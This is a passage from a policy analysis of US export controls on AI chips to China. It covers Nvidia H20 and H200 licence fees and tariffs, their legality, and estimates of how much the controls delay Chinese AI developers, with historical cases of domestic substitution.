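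The detour makes the chips subject to import duty. On 14 January 2026, the day before the rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips. In the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), he justified it by America's dependence on foreign chips, noting that the country fully manufactures only about 10 per cent of the chips it needs. But he exempted chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, consumer products, industry and the public sector, which make up nearly all of the imports on which the US depends. The main chips still subject to the tariff are those passing through on their way to China, and taxing them does not reduce American dependence on Taiwan.

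Companies can often avoid duty on goods that only pass through a country. They can keep the goods in a foreign trade zone, which tariff law treats as outside the country's customs territory, or claim a refund, called drawback, when the goods leave. The H200 arrangement appears to prevent both, since BIS requires testing inside the "customs territory" and Trump's proclamation rules out drawback. His steel and aluminium tariffs also rule out drawback, so the clause may be standard wording, but it matters much more here because most of the taxed goods will leave again.

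The order of events also suggests that the aim was revenue. Trump announced the 25 per cent payment on 8 December 2025, two weeks before the Commerce Secretary sent him the report that is the tariff's official basis. The statute authorises imposing tariffs to adjust imports, but the Congressional Research Service suggests that one could see the policy as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs".

### What the fee and the cap each change

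Suppose Nvidia makes the H200 for $7,500 and sells it for $30,000. These prices are invented, but they match the 75 per cent gross margin that Nvidia reported for the whole company in the quarter to July 2026. Suppose also that American customers have bought 100,000 chips and Chinese companies want 80,000. The fee is 25 per cent of the sale price, and each chip has a TPP of 15,800.

| Policy | Chips sent to China | Total TPP delivered | Nvidia's gross profit | Fee income |
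| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fee or cap | 80,000 | 1.26 billion | $1.8 billion | $0 |
| Fee only | 80,000 | 1.26 billion | $1.2 billion | $600 million |
| Cap only | 50,000 | 790 million | $1.125 billion | $0 |
| Fee and cap | 50,000 | 790 million | $750 million | $375 million |

The fee moves $600 million from Nvidia to the Treasury without changing how much computing power Chinese companies get. The cap keeps 30,000 chips out of China, but it would have changed nothing if Chinese companies had wanted only 40,000.

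A fee can reduce shipments. Nvidia would stop selling if the fee took its whole margin, which in this example would require a rate of 75 per cent. It might also raise its price to $40,000 to keep $30,000 per chip after the fee, and some buyers would then drop out. If Nvidia had too few chips for everyone, it would favour American customers, because it would earn $22,500 on an American sale and $15,000 on a Chinese one. Howell mentions this incentive. So a fee sometimes creates a weak preference for domestic buyers, but it applies equally to civilian and military buyers.

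*Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that Nvidia's sales to China of licensed chips of the H200's generation came to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026. A 25 per cent charge on that would be $600 million. The Treasury may have received less, because the tariff applies to the chips' value at import, which can be lower than the price the Chinese customer pays.

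### Whether the government may charge for a licence

Under ECRA, "no fee may be charged in connection with" an application for an export licence. Former officials raised this as soon as the H20 deal became public, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, asked the administration what legal authority it had. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that both charges break this rule. She works for a group that litigates over technology safety, and she wants companies and states to sue.

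The government can defend its charge on the H200 more easily than its charge on the H20. The 25 per cent H200 charge is formally an import tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. In 1976 the Supreme Court accepted that the president may use licence fees to adjust imports, and in February 2026 it described Section 232 as a law that authorises duties. A manufacturer could also avoid the tariff by making the chips in America, so the charge does not fall on export licences as such. Dong replies that companies are still paying to get a licence, even if the money is collected separately. No court has ruled on how broadly the phrase "in connection with" applies.

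The 15 per cent arrangement may also conflict with the Constitution's Export Clause, which forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. The Supreme Court has applied the clause to taxes on shipping documents and on insurance for exported cargo. General taxes that also fall on exporters are lawful, and so are fees that match the cost of a government service, but a charge based on a percentage of value does not look like payment for a service. The Tax Policy Center called the arrangement in effect an export tax.

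The Export Clause may not cover the H20, because those chips could go from Taiwan to China without entering the United States. The administration routed the H200s through the United States, which gave it a tariff law to rely on but also strengthened the constitutional objection. The fee ban is therefore probably the best argument against the H20 payment, and the Export Clause is probably the best argument against the H200 tariff.

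A court may never decide either question. The companies that pay have little reason to sue, because the government could refuse the licences if they won. The law professor Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, considered the H20 deal likely unconstitutional but doubted that anyone would challenge it soon. Dong lists other possible plaintiffs, including rival chipmakers, American customers who have to wait longer for chips, and states that lose corporate tax when the fee lowers Nvidia's profit. She also argues that courts will enforce the fee ban against BIS because it is clear and mandatory, unlike the vaguer limit in *Changji Esquel*. Two Nvidia shareholders sued in January 2026, but they asked only to see company records.

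### Keeping China dependent

Nvidia makes the main security argument for selling the chips, which is that Chinese customers come to depend on American technology. Chinese engineers who use Nvidia's chips write their programs with its CUDA software, and would have to rewrite and retest much of that work to move to Huawei's chips. Huawei also loses revenue that could fund its next design, and customers who would have found the faults in its current one. If relations got worse, Washington could cut off supplies, leaving Chinese companies with software for chips they could no longer buy.

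Huang was still making this case in April 2026, when he said that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Kessler's remark about strengthening American technology, in BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), is a vaguer version of the same argument.

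But if dependence were the aim, officials would want Chinese companies to buy as many chips as possible at the lowest possible price. Instead, the cap limits how many they can buy and the tariff raises the price. In the example above, Chinese companies that want 80,000 chips and get 50,000 have to find the other 30,000 elsewhere, most likely from Huawei. Officials may have meant the cap as a compromise that allows enough sales to keep engineers on CUDA but too few to close the gap in computing power, but there is no similar explanation for the tariff.

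China also has to buy US chips to become dependent on them, and Beijing has discouraged purchases of the H200. Sacks acknowledged the problem when he said that China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). The US banned sales of the H20 and then allowed them again within a few months, and a buyer who expects to be cut off has good reason to look for another supplier. The threat of a cut-off is also limited because chips already in China would keep working.

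Defenders also argue that Chinese revenue pays for American research, but recent sales pay for little of it. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia spent $7.1 billion on research and development, about 7 per cent of its revenue. At that rate, $2.4 billion of Chinese sales would pay for about $175 million of research. A fully open Chinese market would contribute more, but the security risk would also be higher.

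Opponents of the sales, who include many members of Congress from both parties, point out that the chips deliver computing power at once, while the benefits of dependence are uncertain and come later. The US has approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story in Ya Libnan. The objection holds even if none of these companies is an arm of the military. A company that gets H200s for its commercial work can free other chips for government customers, and the end-user checks cover only the H200s. The objection is serious, but its weight depends on how short of computing power those companies are.

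### Controls as counters in trade talks

Officials have sometimes said outright that they used a chip control as a bargaining chip. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary and Kessler's superior, said the US had held up H20 sales and then agreed to resume them "in the magnets deal with the Chinese". The House Democrats quoted him in their letter as evidence that the administration was bargaining with national security.

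It is good evidence of bargaining, but the bargain may still have served security. If the H20 added little to Chinese military power and China's restrictions on rare earth magnets would have held up American missile production, the exchange passes Schelling's test. But officials had presented the H20 restriction as an indefinite measure against the risk that the chips would be used in supercomputers, and that risk did not depend on magnets. Either they overstated the risk in April or they accepted it in July in exchange for something they valued more.

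The United States opened H200 sales to China after a 2025 summit between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. According to Reuters, the two governments negotiated the licensing arrangement. It was an odd concession to Beijing, which then limited imports of the chip. Huang had lobbied for the sales for months, and Nvidia seems to have wanted them more than the Chinese government did.

Trading controls for concessions also makes cooperation harder for US partners. The US relies on the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan to restrict their own companies, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Washington's reversals make it hard for such partners to plan. A Dutch minister who has made a Dutch company give up Chinese orders for security reasons will find the next request harder to defend if Washington has meanwhile lifted its own restriction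 in exchange for magnets or money.

The administration tightened controls by announcing the remote access rule on 16 November 2026 (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026), while Trump was preparing to meet Xi in Asia (Outlook India, *US-China AI Chip War*, 2026). The timing fits an attempt to gain something to trade, but it also fits a security purpose, because Chinese companies could rent abroad the chips they could not import. The terms of any later relaxation would be better evidence of the rule's purpose than its date. Giving up the rule for Chinese purchases of soybeans would suggest bargaining, whereas giving it up for inspections of Chinese data centres would address the risk that the rule was meant to reduce.

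## Estimating how much a control delays a rival

Licence conditions can reveal what officials want from a control, but even a control sincerely meant to protect security may achieve little. A control's main benefit is delay, meaning how much later a rival gains a capability than it would have without the control. Nobody can observe when the rival would have gained the capability without the control, so every figure for the delay is an estimate.

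How far a rival is behind doesn't show how much a control delayed it, though people usually argue from visible facts like this. Suppose American companies build a certain kind of model in 2027 and Chinese companies build one in 2029. If the Chinese companies would have needed until late 2028 anyway, the control caused only a few months of the two-year gap. A control may also have delayed a rival that has since caught up. If Chinese companies match American ones in 2029 but would have done so in 2027 with all the chips they wanted, the control delayed them by two years.

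### The Soviet gap in semiconductors

In 1986, after decades of CoCom restrictions, the CIA estimated that the Soviet semiconductor industry trailed the American one by eight to nine years. According to Merton, the CIA judged that export controls were only "possibly" a factor in this gap and attributed it more to Soviet production and management. If, for example, Soviet factories would have trailed by seven years in an open market, the controls added one or two. The Soviets had also narrowed the gap by importing Western technology, so its size partly reflects how much technology got past the controls.

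James Noren, a CIA economist, wrote in 2001 that the agency had been "consistently bearish" about the controls because the US often failed to bring other countries along and the Soviets usually found substitutes within their own bloc. He also acknowledged that the agency had struggled to measure illegal acquisitions. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, found that most outside experts agreed Western technology had helped the Soviet military but disagreed on how much.

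The chapter *Western Technology in the Soviet Union* in OTA's study explains why Soviet factories gained so little from new equipment. A manager who installed a new machine lost output during the changeover and might miss the year's quota. If the machine worked well, the bonus lasted only a year, because planners then raised the quota. Research institutes earned credit for new ideas but little for getting them into production. East European officials told Western researchers that copying a Western product and preparing to make it in useful quantities took five to seven years on average, by which time the product was often out of date.

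Smuggled computers did not always go where they would have helped most. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all trying to get the same IBM computer.

An embargo does little harm to a country that would have used the technology badly. Chinese companies are much better at using new technology than Soviet ones were. They sell electronics all over the world, and China has recruited specialists from ASML and TSMC, which the Soviet Union could not have done. A Chinese AI developer would probably put a denied chip to good use, so losing it sets the developer back more than it would have set back a Soviet ministry. But the developer is also better at finding a way around the shortage. The Soviet record therefore doesn't show whether controls on China will cause a long or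 short delay. It does show the need to look for causes of a gap other than the controls, and Galeev and Sastry mention one that applies to China, where companies and local governments stockpile AI chips inefficiently.

A government's reaction to a control is a weak guide to how much the control delays it. Merton suggests that the best indirect evidence that the Cold War controls worked may be how hard Moscow lobbied against them. By that test, Chinese companies aren't very short of chips, because Beijing discouraged them from buying the H200. But Beijing may have accepted a shortage to help its own chipmakers.

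### A formula for the delay

A simple formula converts a shortage of chips into a delay in months. Suppose that without the control a rival would have C units of compute today, and that this amount grows r-fold a year. After t years the rival has C × r^t. Training a model with a certain capability takes N units today, but better methods cut the requirement a-fold a year, so after t years it takes N / a^t. The rival gains the capability when it has enough compute:

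C × r^t = N / a^t

Taking natural logarithms (ln) of both sides and rearranging gives the date:

t = ln(N / C) / (ln a + ln r)

If the control divides the rival's compute by k, then C becomes C / k, which adds ln k to the top of the fraction. The rival gains the capability later by:

delay = ln k / (ln a + ln r)

With a = 3 and r = 2, the rival's compute doubles each year and the amount it needs falls to a third, so its position improves sixfold a year. At that rate, it makes up a fourfold shortfall (k = 4) in 1.386 / 1.792 = 0.77 years, or about nine months. These values are illustrative assumptions. The table keeps a at 3 and varies the shortfall and the growth of the rival's compute.

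| Shortfall (k) | Delay if compute does not grow (r = 1) | Delay if it doubles yearly (r = 2) | Delay if it quadruples yearly (r = 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 4 | 15 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 10 | 25 months | 15 months | 11 months |
| 100 | 50 months | 31 months | 22 months |

Tightening a control has diminishing returns. If a rival's compute doubles every year, a control that cuts it to a quarter of what it would have been delays the rival by 24 months. Cutting it to a hundredth delays the rival by about 80 months. The tighter control leaves the rival with one twenty-fifth as much compute as the looser one, but the delay is only a little over three times as long. Faster progress shortens the delay, although each month may matter more when the technology changes quickly.

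The formula assumes a constant shortfall. A control might instead slow the growth of the rival's compute, say from threefold a year to twofold. The delay is then longer for capabilities that need more compute. With a = 3, a capability that needs 100 times the rival's current compute comes about six months late, and one that needs 10,000 times the current compute comes about eleven months late. A control that seems weak in its first year can still matter later if the rival doesn't find other chips.

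It also assumes that compute limits the rival's progress. An army might need two years to collect data for a targeting system and one year to train the model, with both under way at the same time. Training then has a year of slack, so a control that adds nine months to it doesn't delay the system's entry into service.

A rival that is short of compute can choose which uses to cut. A developer that normally spends a tenth of its compute on its largest training run could respond to a fourfold cut by spending four-tenths of what remains on that run. The largest model would then arrive on time, but the developer would have less compute for experiments, smaller models and customers. A government that cares about one model can therefore probably avoid much of the delay the formula predicts for it.

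### How large the shortfall is

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in their dataset of large AI systems, and China about 15 per cent. The dataset covered at most a fifth of world capacity and counted machines by location, so China's share left out computing that Chinese companies rented abroad.

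The factor k compares the compute China has with what it would have had without the controls. The ratio of 75 to 15 compares the United States with China, so it doesn't justify setting k at 5. According to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States, 23 times the $12.4 billion in China. Private investment excludes state funds, which matter more in China, but American companies would surely have bought more chips than Chinese companies even without the controls. If Chinese companies would have had twice as much compute without the controls, k is 2, regardless of how much American companies have.

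Purchase records would give a better estimate of k. Suppose a Chinese company owns 20,000 chips and has ordered 40,000 more when a ban blocks the order. It gets the equivalent of 10,000 from Chinese makers, smugglers or foreign data centres, so it has 30,000 chips instead of 60,000, and k is 2. The next year it would have bought another 80,000 but gets only 20,000, which leaves it with 50,000 instead of 140,000 and raises k to 2.8. The company gets a quarter of the new chips it wants in both years, but its existing stock keeps k lower at first. This is one reason to expect little visible effect soon after a ban.

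The formula also applies to two countries whose compute grows at the same rate, and individual models allow a rough test of it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations, though it labels that figure speculative. It estimates 4.8 × 10^24 for a Qwen3 model that the Chinese company Alibaba released two weeks earlier, in July 2025. The American model used about 14 times as much compute, which implies a lag of nearly 18 months if a = 3 and r = 2.

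Most measurements of the actual lag are less than half of that. The estimate for GPT-5 could be too high, but there is also good reason to expect the formula to exaggerate the lag, because following takes fewer resources than leading. Chinese developers can read what others publish, copy methods that already work, and use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Once someone else has reached a given capability, the compute a follower needs to match it probably falls faster than threefold a year.

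### How far behind Chinese models are

A lag in months measures how long ago American models could do what the best Chinese models can do now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is how long China will need to match today's American models. Controls are meant to lengthen the forward-looking gap, but estimating it requires forecasts of compute, talent and much else, so most published figures measure the backward-looking gap.

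The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, is one of several groups that measure the lag. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had evaluated (CAISI, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute has estimated how far open-weight models trail the best ones, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that estimate. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave a range for the lag in a report that the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) published in translation. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the most recent figure.

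| Estimate | What it compares | Period | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CNAS, in Huxiu | Chinese and American AI | 2026 | 3 to 12 months |
| UK institute, in The Decoder | Open models and the best models | Early 2025, then a later analysis | 6 to 10 months, then 4 to 7 |
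| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models from any country | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Ahmed | Chinese models and their competitors | November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

CAISI gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, choosing the scores that best fit the pattern of right and wrong answers. A model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between its ability and the task's difficulty, and is 50 per cent when they are equal. Each extra 200 points of ability triples the odds of success. China's DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

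By this measure DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own results made the model look only two months behind, because it did best on the tests DeepSeek chose to publish. The gap varied with the type of task. DeepSeek's model scored 90 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, compared with 96 for GPT-5.5. It scored 32 per cent on a set of hacking challenges, compared with 71, and 44 per cent on a private software test, compared with 78. The hacking gap matters more than the average for a security claim about cyber attacks.

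CAISI has a stake in the result, since it belongs to the same department as BIS. According to NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said when CAISI published its evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models that the evaluation made clear that "American AI dominates". Still, CAISI chose its tests for V4 before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to check that it was running the model properly. Its figure also falls well within Epoch AI's range.

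A single model gives only a rough estimate of the lag. Epoch AI gives the Qwen3 model from July 2025 a score of 145.3, with an error range of 141.9 to 148.4. A score at the top of that range would put it slightly ahead of Grok 4, a leading American model released two weeks earlier, while a score at the bottom would put it about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released five months earlier. The lag also changes abruptly with new releases. In October, Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one independent index. By early December, the Moonshot model trailed the best closed models on that index by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

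Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage, which makes China look closer. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent in the spring of 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gave about 3 per cent in October. These percentages are differences in test scores and don't convert directly into time. When most models can answer nearly every question on a test, a model that is eight months behind may score only a few points lower.

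Even a perfect measurement of the lag wouldn't show how much of it the controls cause. Mistral, the leading French developer, faces no American embargo. Its Medium 3 model scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index in May 2025, a week after Alibaba released a model that scored 139.4. A developer with free access to American chips can therefore trail further behind than a Chinese one. The comparison is imperfect because Mistral is a smaller company than Alibaba, but differences in money, talent and starting date can evidently produce a lag without export controls.

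Comparing the lag before and after the controls doesn't show how much delay they caused either. BIS issued the first chip rule in October 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month, so there is almost no earlier period in which developers competed over such models. Later changes in the lag can also have several causes. The title of Ahmed's article lists three pressures on Chinese developers: export controls, chip technology that is still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation. If American companies stop Chinese ones from training on their models' answers, the lag may grow without any change in the supply of chips.

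### DeepSeek as evidence

Critics of the controls often point to DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took 4.0 × 10^24 operations to train. Grok 3, released four weeks later by the American company xAI, took nearly 90 times as much compute and scored slightly lower on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek trained R1 to work through a problem at length before answering, and the version of Grok 3 in this comparison did not do this, so a better method explains much of the difference. Critics argue that if a new method can replace that much compute, denying a rival compute may not hold it back for long.

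The chips that DeepSeek used make R1 weaker evidence against today's controls. According to its technical report, the company trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to fit the October 2022 limits and could legally sell it in China until the 2023 revision. V3 is therefore good evidence that BIS drew its first limits badly, but much weaker evidence about the effect of later rules, which covered the H800.

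DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies can use them too. If everyone can train the same model with a tenth of the compute, the company with the most chips can still train the best one. R1 therefore has a limited effect on the security argument that controls preserve a lead. It does more to weaken the argument that controls delay a fixed danger, such as a model that can find unknown flaws in well-defended software, because training with less compute lets more people build one sooner.

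Some critics go further and argue that scarcity pushed Chinese engineers to find better methods. Suppose a control divides a rival's compute by four but also makes its methods improve fourfold a year instead of threefold. If its compute doubles yearly either way, the rival would stay behind where it would otherwise have been for almost five years, and then move ahead. This happens only if the faster improvement lasts for years and the engineers would not have found the same methods without the control. Companies with plenty of chips also look for better methods to save money, so the effect is probably smaller. But it is a reason to be less confident about long delays.

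DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money. That supports the view that the controls held DeepSeek back, although he may also have had other reasons to blame Washington. Critics of the controls cite the success of DeepSeek's R1, and supporters can now cite its V4 Pro, which CAISI found to be eight months behind. Neither model can prove whether the controls work, because neither shows what DeepSeek would have built with more chips.

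Evidence from inside the company would be more useful. A training run postponed or a model shrunk for lack of chips would suggest a real delay. If engineers had spare chips and were waiting for better data, the controls did not cause the delay. Researchers could look for this evidence in technical reports, court records and interviews with former staff.

### Training one model and running many copies

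In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it described as the world's largest open model. Within days it ran short of computing power to serve the model and stopped accepting new subscribers. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions*, report that requests over 48 hours had far exceeded the company's forecast and were approaching the limit of its capacity. Moonshot said it would use all its available computing power for existing subscribers and add capacity as fast as it could. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, linked the suspension to China's wider difficulty in obtaining AI chips.

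A surge like that could overwhelm a company in any country, so the suspension alone is modest evidence of a shortage caused by controls. It would be stronger evidence if Moonshot had tried to rent more chips and found none at a normal price. In October Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, which it had made by training K3 further, so the shortage that kept customers out in July did not prevent the company from improving its model within about three months.

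Controls may therefore limit how widely Chinese companies can offer a model more than they delay the model itself. Chan, who testified to Congress in April 2026, said that Chinese policymakers care less about reaching human-level general AI than about using AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. If so, a shortage of chips for running models interferes with their plans more directly than having a best model that is several months behind.

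The formula also works for running copies of a model if *a* stands for the yearly fall in the compute each copy needs. But for some threats, how many copies a rival can run at a given moment matters more than when it reaches a particular number. The intelligence agency in the earlier example needs 80,000 chips to run 10,000 copies. If each copy can search one program for flaws in a day, the agency can search a million programs in 100 days. With a quarter of the chips, it can run 2,500 copies, and the same search takes 400 days. Defenders get 300 more days to find and repair the flaws, even if the agency had the model from the start.

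Whether the agency ends up with only a quarter of the chips it would have had depends on its government. Suppose the country would have had a million chips without the control and has 250,000 with it. The agency's 80,000 would have been 8 per cent of the total and are now 32 per cent. A determined government could still take that many from commercial users, but this would harm its industry much more than it would have without the control. Chips may not be the only obstacle, either. The CNAS report judged that Chinese models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that energy use and slow responses had kept the armed forces from deploying them widely.

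Moonshot's shortage also did little to stop others from using its models. The company planned to publish the weights of K3.1 Pro in November 2026, which would let companies outside China run it on Nvidia chips they can buy freely.

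## Checking whether the target builds its own substitutes

Indigenous substitution means that the target replaces a denied item with one it designs or makes itself. The most common argument that chip controls defeat their own purpose is that a rival that can't buy chips may learn to make them. Estimates of delay also depend on substitution, because a rival with its own growing supply makes up a shortfall sooner.

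### How denial protects a domestic maker

Like any export ban, a ban on Nvidia's chips protects producers in the target country from foreign competition. A Chinese company that would have bought from Nvidia has to buy a Chinese chip, even a slower one with worse software, or go without.

The Chinese maker now has revenue and guaranteed customers. Those customers' engineers rewrite their programs for its chips, which makes the customers less likely to switch back. Its factory also improves with practice. In many industries, the cost of a unit falls by a fairly constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles. If the fall is 20 per cent, a chip that cost $10,000 when the factory had made 10,000 of them costs $5,120 after three doublings, when it has made 80,000.

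Denying a country chips also makes subsidies for its own chipmakers easier to justify. Officials who oppose spending public money on inferior chips can normally point out that better ones are for sale abroad. After a ban they no longer can, and supporters can call the subsidy a security measure.

Economists call this kind of shelter infant-industry protection. Governments usually provide it through import tariffs, which raise prices for their own consumers. Here a foreign government provides it through export controls, but Chinese chip buyers still bear the cost.

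But controls can also deprive the domestic maker of things it needs, such as factory equipment, memory chips and foreign colleagues. Since October 2022, the United States has both helped Huawei by banning exports of Nvidia's chips and hurt it by banning exports of the machines that make advanced chips.

For any substitute, it helps to ask:

- Was the programme already under way before the denial? If so, the control is responsible only for any change in its speed.
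- Does the substitute match the denied item in both performance and quantity? One impressive machine is not much use to an agency that needs 80,000 chips.
- Which inputs still come from abroad? A country that makes its own chips on foreign equipment has moved its dependence to another product.

Buying the same item from a third country is different from building a substitute, although people often count both as China "replacing" American technology. Bonnet and colleagues found that chipmaking equipment from Europe, Japan and Singapore took the place of American equipment, which gave China new suppliers but did not make it more self-sufficient.

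### Soviet, Indian and Chinese computers

In the late 1950s, Soviet computer designers were serious competitors to Western ones. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010), a history thesis, describes how the Soviet leadership gave up that position in 1967 by making imports of foreign computers part of its plan for the industry and moving resources from original research to copying Western designs. The main design copied was IBM's System/360, a family of compatible machines announced in 1964. The Soviet bloc's first copies appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next family.

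The copies gave Soviet users thousands of computers that could run programs written for IBM machines. But copying was bound to keep the Soviet Union behind, and the country abandoned much of its own design work. A former deputy minister of the radio industry later said that it had chosen the wrong one of "the two possible paths of development".

Denial was only part of the reason. The 1967 decision came within months of the US relaxing its rules on computer technology for Eastern Europe, and Cappiello argues that the new chance to buy from the West encouraged Moscow to neglect its own designers. But her evidence is mainly the order of events, and the bad incentives in Soviet factories would have held back original designs too.

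India's substitute was more successful. In the 1980s the US refused to sell India a powerful Cray supercomputer, fearing that it would help with nuclear weapons and missiles, and approved only a weaker one for weather forecasting. India set up a national computing centre in 1988, which completed the PARAM 8000 in 1991. The version with 256 processors had a peak speed of about a billion operations per second, similar to a large Cray of the mid-1980s, though only for problems that programmers could split into many parts. The processors came from Inmos, a British company, so the substitute worked only as long as nobody restricted ordinary processors.

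In China's best-known case of substitution, the US stopped Intel in 2015 from supplying processors to upgrade Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place using processors designed in China. It was nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2 on the standard ranking test.

TaihuLight was probably under way before the Intel ban, although people often describe it as China's response. Little more than a year was too short to design a processor, manufacture about 40,000 of them and build a supercomputer, and an earlier Sunway processor had already powered a Chinese supercomputer in 2011. The direct replacement for the Intel chips was a processor from China's National University of Defense Technology. The upgraded Tianhe-2 entered the rankings with it in 2018, about three years after the planned date, so the ban probably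 delayed that machine.

TaihuLight was also less impressive than its ranking suggested. It was slower than the older Tianhe-2 on a second test, which depends more on how fast a machine moves data. In 2021 the US put several organisations behind China's supercomputers on the Entity List, including Sunway's chip designers.

### What happened to Chinese firms after earlier controls

Famous cases are a biased sample because failed substitutes rarely become famous. Studies of thousands of firms avoid that problem, but they usually measure patents, which are only a rough guide to working technology.

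The best evidence that controls encourage innovation comes from *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which studies a 2007 American rule that restricted goods with military uses in China. BIS had first proposed to cover 77 product categories, but dropped 18 after public comments and a review. The study could therefore compare Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. It covered roughly 10,000 firms up to 2013.

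The affected firms' imports of restricted goods from the US fell in value by 89.5 per cent, relative to the comparison group. Their imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55.4 per cent, so other foreign suppliers filled only part of the gap. Their spending on research and development rose by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent. They applied for more patents both in fields related to the restricted goods and in unrelated fields, which suggests that they were changing their products and not just copying what they had lost.

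The response was even larger among Chinese suppliers of similar goods. Their patent applications in the restricted fields rose by 361 per cent, from about 2 a year for every 100 firms to about 9. The percentage is so high because they started with so few, but the pattern is what one would expect if denial gives domestic makers new customers.

Several things weaken the study as evidence about AI chips:

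- BIS dropped the 18 categories partly because they mattered less to the military. Beijing may have been giving more support to militarily useful fields anyway, which would make the rule's effect look larger than it was.
- When the researchers matched firms more closely on their earlier growth and research, the increase in patents held up but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant.
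- They identified suppliers from 2014 tax records, so suppliers that had gone out of business by then are missing.
- The affected firms' sales fell by 3.4 per cent. More patents did not make up for the lost imports, at least by 2013.

A different kind of control had nearly the opposite effect. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), examined Chinese firms that BIS put on the Entity List between 2013 and 2019. After listing, their patent applications fell by 9.9 per cent compared with similar firms, or by 14.0 per cent after adjusting for quality. Firms that had worked with American inventors before the listing accounted for the whole decline, and the strongest innovators lost less.

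These findings can be reconciled because the firms in the 2007 study mostly lost access to certain products, whereas listed firms also lost American research partners, who are harder to replace. The World Bank paper also found a modest rise in patents in fields that supply ideas to the sanctioned ones. Han, Jiang and Mei (2026) similarly found in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* that sanctioned firms and their customers did worse, while firms upstream of them became more productive and did more original research.

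Huawei is in both positions. It has been on the Entity List since 2019, and it supplies chips to Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's best ones. These studies suggest that the listing hurts its research and the chip ban helps it, but they can't show which effect is larger.

Han and colleagues also warn about using patents to measure success. Chinese firms in sectors with weaker links to American technology applied for more patents but had lower profits and productivity. They were partly reinventing things they could have bought or licensed more cheaply. That is mostly waste for a civilian industry, but an army that needs a secure supply may accept the extra expense, so low profits don't prove that substitution has failed.

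### Using less of the restricted input

The target of a control can also learn to need less of the denied item, as happened after China restricted exports of rare earth elements in 2010. Prices outside China rose by a factor of 10 to 45 and stayed high for about five years, until China relaxed the limits after losing a WTO case.

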